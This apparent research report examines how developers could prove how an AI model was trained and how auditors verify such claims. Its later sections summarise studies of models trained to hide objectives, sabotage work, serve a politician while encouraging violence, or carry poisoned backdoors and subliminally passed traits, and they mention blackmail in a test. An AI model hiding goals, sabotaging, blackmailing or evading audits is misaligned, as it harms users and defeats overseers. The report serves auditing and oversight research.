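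3. It encodes the grid as polynomials and commits to them. If every equation in the grid holds, the polynomials satisfy a matching identity.
4. A hash of the commitments picks a random point. Alder gives the values of the polynomials there, with a short proof that they match what it committed to.
5. Anyone can check that the identity holds at that point.

One point is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. There are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, so even if *d* were a billion, the chance of a false identity holding at the chosen point would be less than 1 in 2²²⁰. Alder also mixes in random numbers so that the values reveal nothing about the data or weights.

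Such a proof covers every training step, so Alder could not hide even one falsified segment, which spot checks would probably miss.

The arithmetic has to change, however. The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime, so fractions have to be scaled up and rounded, and there is no ordinary division. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use

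2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

For 7 ÷ 2, this gives 16 = 4*b* + *r*, so *b* is 4 and *r* is 0. Earlier systems always rounded down, which lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 70.4 to 59.1 percent. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every chip, so rounding differences cannot cause an honest developer to fail. But Alder would have to train in this arithmetic from the start, so it could not use the method to prove an ordinary run it finished last year.

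### ZkAudit's two stages

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built a system called ZkAudit that separates the proof of training from the questions people ask about it later.

In the first stage, the developer publishes a commitment to each item of training data. A public source of random numbers, or a hash of all the commitments, fixes the order in which the model sees the items. Without this rule, a developer could plant a backdoor by choosing the order, even with clean data. The developer then proves each training step and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. Training may start from random weights or from a public model, but in the second case the proof doesn't cover how the public model was made.

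In the second stage, someone sends the developer an audit function, a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs it in private and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program correctly on the committed files. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tried four kinds of question:

- **Copyright.** The program reduces each training image to a list of features and checks that none is too similar to the features of the copyright holder's image. This cost $108 for a dataset of 1,020 flower photographs.
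- **Demographics.** The program estimates the demographic group of each item and reports summary statistics. This involves the same amount of computation as the copyright check and cost the same.
- **Censorship.** The program compares an item's ranking in a recommender system with those of randomly chosen items, to see whether the system is suppressing it. It cost $0.42 to estimate the ranking to within 5 percentage points and $10.59 to within 1.
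- **Counterfactuals.** The developer trains the recommender twice, changing an input or setting the second time, and proves how the results differ. This cost $8,456.

The copyright check would be useful to Marsh because, unlike a comparison of hashes, it could find altered copies of a virus sequence without revealing the data. But at about 10 cents an item, checking a billion documents would cost around $100 million. Marsh would also have to choose the similarity measure and threshold well. Otherwise, Alder could give a valid proof that the check found no match even though the data contained an altered copy.

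Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that the counterfactual audit cost only 0.07 percent as much as the average financial audit of an S&P 500 company. The comparison favors the counterfactual audit because their recommender has only about a million parameters.

Proving one training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds for a small image classifier, depending on how precisely the system represented the numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a complete fine-tuning run would cost an estimated $282 at the low end, with accuracy staying within 1 percent of normal. A technique for combining repeated steps, which had not yet been implemented, might cut costs tenfold or more.

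ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, which many developers treat as a trade secret. Because each training item has its own public commitment, anyone can also count the items. Like attestation, ZkAudit does not detect a backdoor planted in the training data.

It also still requires some trust. The version tested relies on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure as long as at least one of them was honest. Another version needs no such parameters but produces larger proofs.

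### The cost of proving every step

Garg and co-authors produced the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, presented Kaizen, which handles networks with many layers. Kaizen combines the proofs from successive training steps, so the final proof stays short however long the training lasts.

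Each training step still takes time to prove. Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training had would take more than two years, and Open-1B is about 160 times larger than the classifier. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network of about the same size as the classifier, so proving time depends heavily on the design. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that neither system handles softmax, a function that turns a model's scores into probabilities and that language models need.

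The closest anyone has come to proving the training of a large language model is proving single steps of fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, training only a small number of added weights. For the slowest model, one step on one example took about four minutes to prove, plus nine minutes to commit to the intermediate results. At that rate, proving a single pass over 10,000 examples would take one high-end GPU about three months.

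Proving facts about training from scratch is much less feasible. Liu and Sharma say cryptographic proofs of training are usually too slow to be practical. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question which facts about modern training developers can feasibly prove, given that the training is partly random and spread over many machines.

A developer can save work by proving only a sample of the training steps. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the developer commits to its intermediate results and then proves steps chosen at random. This would let Marsh spot-check Alder's training without seeing any data, but it would be as likely as re-execution to miss a small lie. So far it works only for simple models.

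*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a finished model is close to the mathematically best one for its data, without proving each training step. This suits models such as logistic regression, which have a single best solution that a proof can refer to, but not large neural networks, which lack one.

### Proving a score instead of a training run

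*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also avoids proving the training steps, and its method works for much larger models. The method proves the result of a test, although the paper calls it a "proof of training".

Marsh would first announce a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores. The score is usually the loss. Marsh would reveal the test passages only after Alder had committed to its weights, so that Alder could not tune the model to them. Alder would then run the model on the passages and prove that the committed weights produced the reported score. The proof covers only this run, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of training steps.

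However Alder trained the model, the proof supports the claim that these weights achieve this score on passages chosen after Alder committed to the weights. Alder could also prove that the weights score better than an earlier checkpoint. Both are examples of the third claim in a certificate, that the weights have the stated properties.

It does not support the first two claims, because the proof involves no training data, training code or training steps. Alder could pass with weights it had stolen, or with a model trained on the forbidden virus sequences. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

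One proposed test for memorised text is to measure the model's loss on a single passage. Marsh could try this with a virus sequence, but the result would be only a clue, because the model might predict the sequence well after seeing a similar one, or badly after seeing the sequence itself once, early in training.

The table compares the computing resources each system needs. The figures for the first two systems come from Liang and colleagues, who re-ran Garg and co-authors' code on their own hardware.

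| System | Model and number of parameters | What one proof covers | Time to commit | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and co-authors | Logistic regression, 1,000 | A training run | 62 min | 10 min | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10.1 million | One training step | 3.6 min | 15 min | 0.13 s | 1.6 MB |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million | One training step on one image | Included in proving | Up to 5.5 min | 0.01 s | 9 kB |
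| zkLoRA | Language models, 3–13 billion | One fine-tuning step on one example | 2.6–9.2 min | 2–4.2 min | 1.9–3.7 s | Not reported |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | One test on 512 tokens; no training | 2.3–3.4 min | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17–20 MB |

The hardware differed, so small differences in time mean little. The zkLLMPoT times are also sums of separate measurements of the model's main operations, run on synthetic data, rather than timings of complete proofs. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the sum is 131 seconds.

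The developer has to commit to the weights only once per model. This took about two minutes per billion parameters, so if that rate held, a trillion-parameter model would take 34 to 40 hours on one GPU, which a large developer could easily spare. Each test passage adds more time, however. At the speeds in the table, 1,000 passages of 512 tokens would take 11 to 16 hours for a model with just over a billion parameters.

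Marsh would also have to show Alder the passages, which the double-blind pilot avoided by using a sealed environment. The proof applies to a copy of the weights converted to whole numbers, so Marsh might not have tested the version that Alder serves. Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit copy raises the same problem.

### What a data authority's signature adds

A proof of training ties the weights to a commitment to the training data, but a commitment to real hospital records looks the same as a commitment to forged ones. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a description of each dataset, which contains a hash of the contents and labels such as "cancer" or "age 65+". A developer can then prove that it holds a validly signed description without revealing the data.

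ZKPROV does not prove any training steps, in order to save time. Instead, the developer calculates how much fine-tuning changed the weights in each layer and multiplies the changes by a list of pseudorandom numbers, **v**, derived from its commitments to the signature and description:

*B* = (*W* − *W*₀) · **v**,

where *W*₀ and *W* are the layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. It proves that the signature is valid and that it calculated *B* correctly. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the proof took 1.5 seconds to generate according to one of the paper's tables and 122 seconds according to another.

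Namazi and colleagues say this gives statistical assurance that the model could not have reached its final state without the signed data. The equations do not support that conclusion, because they hold for any *W*. A developer could obtain a signed dataset, train on something else, calculate *B* from the resulting weights and pass every check. The paper's formal security proof rules out forged signatures, which is a much weaker guarantee. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen, and that would link the weights to the signed data.

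If a trusted biosecurity body signed a collection of screened gene sequences, Alder could prove that every sequence it trained on belonged to the collection. Marsh would then not have to search the secret data for anything that might be dangerous, because the proof would fail if Alder had trained on any sequence outside the collection.

The biosecurity body would still have to screen the sequences properly, and Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority in their scheme is honest. Allen and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can establish which website the report came from, but not whether it is raining. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data is valid. If a file labelled "screened" contains a dangerous sequence, every proof in this family will still confirm that Alder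 trained on that file.

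## Whether the public can rely on a private sign-off

Whichever method Marsh uses, the public receives a signed statement about files it cannot see, and the statement depends partly on Marsh's judgement. Advocates of publication argue that nobody should have to rely on one organisation's word.

### The case for publishing everything

An auditor may serve the interests of the company it audits, receive misleading files, or lack the expertise for the job. In each case, the public sees the same clean certificate it would see after a good audit.

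Even an honest and competent auditor can benefit from a second reader. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. Another statistician might have reached a different answer, but nobody outside the two organisations can analyse the redacted evidence.

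Evaluators' expertise is also in doubt. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes open questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. Donaghy and colleagues point out that some biases are difficult or impossible to detect until someone examines the subject they affect. Marsh may employ a virologist and still have nobody who would notice a slant in the model's advice on pensions. If the record were published, anyone could search it for the problem they know best, and search it again in ten years with better tools.

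Donaghy and colleagues want a record that anyone can replay exactly, like Open-1B's. They consider even publishing the weights, the data and the training recipe insufficient. Theirs is the strongest version of the case, since it removes the need for a trusted auditor if enough people replay the record.

### The developer's reply

Developers answer that releasing some of this material would be dangerous or would damage their business. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues want much more scrutiny of developers, but they agree that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

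If Alder published its weights, it would be giving its product away, and anyone could train the model further to stop refusing dangerous requests. Publishing the dataset to prove that it contains no virus sequences would distribute any that Alder's screening had missed, and Alder could not take them back.

These are good reasons to keep the weights and some of the data secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how the audit went. Alder and Marsh could publish who chose the auditor, who paid, how many segments Marsh re-ran, how many failed and which requests Alder refused, without giving a competitor or a terrorist much help. Experience in other industries suggests that such arrangements largely determine whether a sign-off is reliable.

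### What happens when companies choose their auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly emissions audit by an auditor they hire and pay. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for filing a false report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, nevertheless found the system "largely corrupted". Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). A genuine audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore paid too little to have taken all the readings they reported.

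With the state regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
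- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

For comparison, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the ordinary plants, where 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed the plant within the legal limit, often only just. The reforms cut false passes by about 80 percent, which would leave roughly 6 percent of readings as false passes. Auditors of ordinary plants understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the reforms closed 50 to 70 percent of that gap.

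Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these same firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not chosen them. The reforms therefore did not work simply by recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, emissions at the reformed plants were also 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, which can include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the most severe consequences from a truthful report.

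The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings do little good if auditors still win business by being lenient. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

Re-execution would suit such back-checks well. Suppose 50 of Alder's 1,000 segments are false, and Marsh reports that the 60 it drew all passed. About three of those 60 should have failed. A second auditor that repeats 12 of the 60 has a 49 percent chance of finding at least one of the three, using 1.2 percent of the training compute. It would find it harder to check a judgement such as "the risk is low", because two honest experts can disagree about it.

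Random assignment would be harder to copy, because Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, while few organisations can evaluate a leading AI model. Alder would also have to trust its secrets to whichever auditor it was assigned, even one that worked for a competitor.

### How independent AI evaluators are

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The arrangements are weak by Gujarat's standards, because Anthropic chose its own evaluators and the published terms don't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of their work.

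Anthropic pays Accenture, although it has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR took no payment for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

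Personal ties, as well as money, can compromise an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges would add personal relationships to these criteria. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. A central fund would not solve the problem of personal ties, though rotating several evaluators might reduce it.

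METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public, most clearly over whether the company's July models might already have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator anxious to please could easily have left that out. The newer terms also make it harder for Anthropic to silence METR. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

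Staffing is a more practical limit. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the November assessment for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. That may be enough to judge a company's argument, but it would not be enough to check much of a training record. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from better terms, but the Gujarat results support its last point, since truthful audits reduced pollution where plants had penalties to fear.

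### Ten years of reading Huawei's source code

Britain has tried something close to a permanent confidential audit. In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined the secret source code of the equipment it sold to British telephone networks. By 2020 the centre had 39 staff, who needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

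Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, much as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors. But the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the programme of work, and the NCSC's head chaired an Oversight Board that reported on the centre every year, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked annually that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. It did not assess the quality of the centre's technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately.

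The HCSEC Oversight Board's conclusions became less favourable over time. Its *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had done enough to show that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Its *2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Li and Soo report the same verdict in 2019, and a finding that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* describes a third verdict of limited assurance the following year.

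One reason was that the specialists could not be sure they were reading the right code. The NCSC wanted the centre to show routinely that the programs installed in British networks matched those it could build from the source code it held, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the Board as saying that Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary", the compiled program that the equipment runs. The specialists therefore had the same problem that Marsh has when it retrains Alder's model and compares hashes.

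The problem of matching source code to installed equipment took a decade to bring under control. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that in 2020, for eight builds, Huawei supplied source code that the centre could easily link to the deployed product. The company promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. Publishing the source code years earlier would have let more people look for flaws, but they would have had the same trouble matching it to the equipment.

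In 2019 the centre found critical weaknesses in equipment that handled users' connections, and Huawei fixed them. But the Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020. The inspectors could report bad engineering but could not make Huawei improve it.

The Board published damaging conclusions year after year even though Huawei owned the centre. The most likely explanation is that the state, not the company, controlled the assessment. This control had limits. In 2020 a contractual matter restricted the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the Board objected. Huawei also delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late, though the Board thought this did no harm.

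The public could believe the 2021 report's criticism of Huawei without seeing any code. The Board, including Huawei's executive, agreed the report unanimously, and a company has little reason to endorse false criticism of itself. A company's endorsement gives no such support to a favourable certificate, because the company would gladly endorse it whether or not it was true.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

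A developer can publish more than a signature while keeping its files private, or it can involve more people in the secret checking. These arrangements differ in what they reveal and whom the public still has to trust.

| Arrangement | What the public sees | What each auditor sees | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of hashes | Which file was certified, when and by whom | Everything the audit needs | The auditor |
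| Escrow with later release | Hashes now, the files later | Everything the audit needs | The auditor until release, and the custodian |
| Several auditors repeating the same checks | Each auditor's verdict | Everything the checks need | At least one of the auditors |
| Checking divided among auditors | Who signed for which segment | Part of the data, but full copies of the weights | Each auditor, for its own part |
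| Full publication | Everything | Everything | Nobody, if enough outsiders check |

**A public log** is the cheapest option. Marsh posts the hash of the certified weights, the date and its signature to a list that anyone can read and that only allows additions. The log's operator publishes a single hash computed from all the entries. Anyone can then confirm that an entry is included by checking a short chain of hashes, about 20 for a log with a million entries. If the operator later altered or deleted an entry, the log's hash would no longer match the one that outsiders had saved. Outsiders also need to compare their saved hashes with one another, in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

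The log prevents Alder from backdating a certificate or showing different ones to the regulator and the hospitals. If auditors had to log every engagement when it began, the log could also expose the shopping around for auditors that corrupted Gujarat's audits. A developer that dismissed two auditors before a third approved its model would leave two unfinished entries. The log would reveal how many models Alder was having audited, which might interest competitors, but nothing about the models' contents.

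**Escrow** lets outsiders check the auditor's work later. Alder deposits the certified files with a custodian and commits in advance to a date or condition for releasing them, such as when public models exceed this one in every dangerous ability that regulators track. Once the files are released, outsiders can confirm that they match the logged hash and repeat Marsh's tests. If the original test was recorded in full inside a sealed environment, they can compare the results question by question. Before release, a zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed model produced a particular answer.

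Delay weakens the deterrent, because Alder may keep what it gained by cheating and may care less about a distant penalty. In the earlier example, where the penalty was nine times the gain, any chance of detection above 10 percent was enough to deter cheating. If Alder keeps the gain and gives a later penalty only half its weight, the chance must exceed 22 percent. Release could still be the stronger deterrent, since thousands of outsiders may find what one auditor missed.

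However, Alder can never release some files, such as personal records and dangerous sequences, because they stay sensitive long after the model is obsolete. If Alder releases only the weights, outsiders can retest the model's properties but cannot check how Alder trained it. Thieves could also steal the weights from the custodian, though Alder could encrypt them and divide the key among several custodians.

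**Several auditors** can repeat the same computation, so the public needs only one of them to be honest. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation, and Gensyn's Verde system applied it to machine learning in 2025. If their results agree, everyone accepts them. If the results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, much as in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, and then to one operation within that step, such as multiplying two matrices. The referee performs that operation and rejects whoever got it wrong. The method works only if the arithmetic is bitwise reproducible.

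If each of three auditors had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three were corrupt would be one in a thousand. But their failures would not be independent if Alder chose and paid all of them, so refereed delegation needs something like Gujarat's reforms to achieve those odds. More auditors also make a leak more likely. If each had a 2 percent chance of leaking Alder's secrets, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 6 percent. The referee adds little to this risk, since it sees the inputs to only one operation. It also cannot settle disputes about whether a document is dangerous or a test was fair, because calculation can't answer those questions.

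**Dividing the checking** lets a group cover far more of the training than one auditor could. Donaghy and colleagues designed Open-1B's audit this way. If 20 auditors each re-ran 50 of Alder's 1,000 segments, they would cover the whole run. Suppose one auditor were corrupt and Alder had falsified one segment. If the segments were assigned at random after Alder had committed to its record, an honest auditor would get the false one 95 percent of the time, while Marsh's sample of 60 would include it only 6 percent of the time. Checking every segment would take as much computing as the original training run and cost about $50 million instead of $3 million.

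Volunteers need to coordinate to cover every training step. Open-1B's training run has 80,957 steps. If volunteers did that many replays, choosing a step at random each time, they would still miss about 37 percent of the steps, and covering every step would take about 960,000 replays on average. A public list of finished steps would avoid the duplication, but a dishonest volunteer could then mark a false step as checked. At least two people who are unlikely to be working together therefore need to check each step.

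For a secret model, dividing the work this way protects the data better than it protects the weights. Each of the 20 auditors would see only a twentieth of the training run's data, but would need a complete checkpoint to re-run any segment. An auditor assigned the last few segments would hold a model almost identical to the final one. Alder could keep all the checkpoints on one isolated cluster and let the auditors work there, or divide the checks by layer, as AFTUNE does, so that no auditor held the whole model.

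## What a verified training history says about a model's behaviour

If 20 auditors re-ran every segment of Alder's training and found no discrepancy, the public would know how Alder made its weights, but a hospital would still want to know whether the model gives safe advice. Supporters of verified training hope that an auditor who knows how a model was made can largely predict what it will do. This is reasonable for some properties, but developers with complete records of their own training have failed to predict others.

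### How the record can guide an audit

Choi and colleagues argue that auditors can choose their tests better if they know the training data. If Alder's dataset contains many texts on exploiting software flaws, Marsh should test the model's hacking ability thoroughly. If it contains few of the example answers that make models safer, Marsh should test how the model responds to dangerous requests. If the list of training data isn't verified, Alder could leave out the hacking texts and steer Marsh towards the wrong tests.

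The record may also help Marsh decide which stage of training to examine most closely. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers started with versions of two Gemini models that had completed only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gave these versions supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but skipped later stages such as reinforcement learning. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of refusals, cheating and misaligned choices. The researchers warn that other developers' models may differ. If Alder's model followed the same pattern, Marsh could spend most of its time on the example answers, which are usually a small part of the data.

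A record can expose tampering that feasible testing would miss. In 2022, Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing can detect. If Alder planted one by editing its finished weights, it would have to leave the edit out of its record. An exact replay of the last stretch of training would then give a different hash from that of the edited weights, although Marsh still could not find the backdoor.

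### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and co-authors at Anthropic (2025), reports the best-known experiment on what auditors can find with different kinds of access. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover what it was.

The objective involved reward models, which developers use during training to score another model's answers. Reward models have flaws, such as preferring answers with some irrelevant feature, and the hidden objective was to exploit these flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the three stages of training:

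1. The model read invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend a film.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting most of them.
3. A final stage taught it to hide the objective when questioned.

In the replication, the model also exploited flaws that had been left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than a set of specific habits.

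Three of the four teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data. Even their study of the model's internals drew on that data, because they used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a model's activations down into recognisable concepts) trained on the invented documents.

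The result supports giving auditors the training data, but it does not isolate the data's effect, because the fourth team also lacked the weights. The task was unusually easy for auditors who could read the data, since the documents described the flaws in plain English. A developer with something to hide would be unlikely to leave a description of it in the dataset.

Marks and co-authors found two indirect questioning methods that revealed information about the flaws, one in 1.2 percent of attempts and the other in 11.4 percent. In the replication, on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, both methods almost always failed. This suggests that auditors who can only ask questions may do even worse against a better-trained model.

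### Exercises with newer models

Three studies from 2026 tested other parts of the problem, though none repeated the comparison between teams with different access.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including three they trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. An AI agent tested each model in about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor reviewed the results. The auditor correctly identified all five within two hours.

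Marsh might therefore catch open misbehaviour without a training record. But the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the conversations with clear evidence got lost among thousands of others. And none of the saboteurs had been trained to evade an audit.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained to deny it. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access could make ten guesses about each model, and one of them was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. With its best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, the success rate rose to 58 percent.

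That tool found the behaviour in more than 80 percent of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when the model had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession. Some tools that helped the investigator with easy models made it worse on hard ones. With a verified record, Marsh would know which kind of training Alder had used, and so how much confidence to place in an audit that found nothing.

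The clearest evidence that it helps to read the training data comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to secretly serve a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views, even violently. They did so in about 70 percent of such conversations and otherwise behaved normally.

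Five questioning methods never exposed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. When the auditor also knew who the politician was, the methods sometimes worked, but in no more than 17 percent of attempts.

Lamerton and Roger then had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data. As the poisoned examples became rarer, more of its warnings were false alarms.

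A backdoor may need far less than 3 percent. Lamerton and Roger cite a finding that about 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant one during pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, a random sample would have to cover about 1.2 percent of the dataset, or 12 million documents out of a billion. An AI reader could get through that many, but it would also have to recognise the poisoned document. Encouragement of political violence is easy to recognise, but other data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would notice.

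### Harmless data that passes on a trait

In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the filtered answers, which consisted only of numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and about 60 percent of the time afterwards.

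More dangerous traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. Students of a malicious teacher gave more unethical answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. One student recommended murder, and Live Science quoted its answer in the title of an article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*.

The effect is less mysterious when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's love of owls comes from a small change to its weights, Δ. For any prompt *x*, its output differs from the student's by approximately *J*(*x*)Δ, where the matrix *J*(*x*) records how much each weight affects each output. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

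*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)Δ.

The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖*J*(*x*)Δ‖², which cannot be negative. In this approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer. Cloud and co-authors proved a result of this kind. If the student had started from different weights, the same change might have affected it differently. In their experiments, the trait passed only between very similar models.

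Later work has weakened that condition. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shared starting weights are not necessary. They trained many students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the size of the effect in those students.

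| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but the rise was as large as 61 points when both the starting weights and the data order differed. The models were small, most with 160 million parameters, so these figures may not apply to a model like Alder's.

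An auditor would struggle to see such a trait in the data. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones were associated with a trait (*Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*). An AI reader in a sealed environment would probably have the same difficulty.

The dataset may not even contain the pattern. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed which animal a model named as its favourite, using uniformly random numbers and no teacher model. They estimated which numbers would push the model towards a chosen animal, then set the training code to ignore some of the others. Marsh would find nothing wrong with the numbers, so it would have to notice the selection in the code. It could not rely on a standard list of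 suspicious numbers, because the effective ones varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different random seeds. Long and Paulo call these results preliminary.

Examining the weights may reveal more. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without using the training data. It also cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Marsh could try both methods, but researchers have developed them on traits they planted themselves.

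Marsh could at least use the record to spot the danger. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and the more closely the two are related, the more likely a trait is to pass on. Alder's record should therefore identify the model that wrote each generated document and the weights that model started from. Marsh could then test the older model's behaviour as well as the new one's.

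### Removing the examples may leave the behaviour

Google DeepMind had full access to Gemini's training history and still could not trace some of the model's behaviour to particular examples. The company's paper *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often works poorly. The traits it covers include refusing to believe that the year is 2026 and using blackmail in a contrived test.

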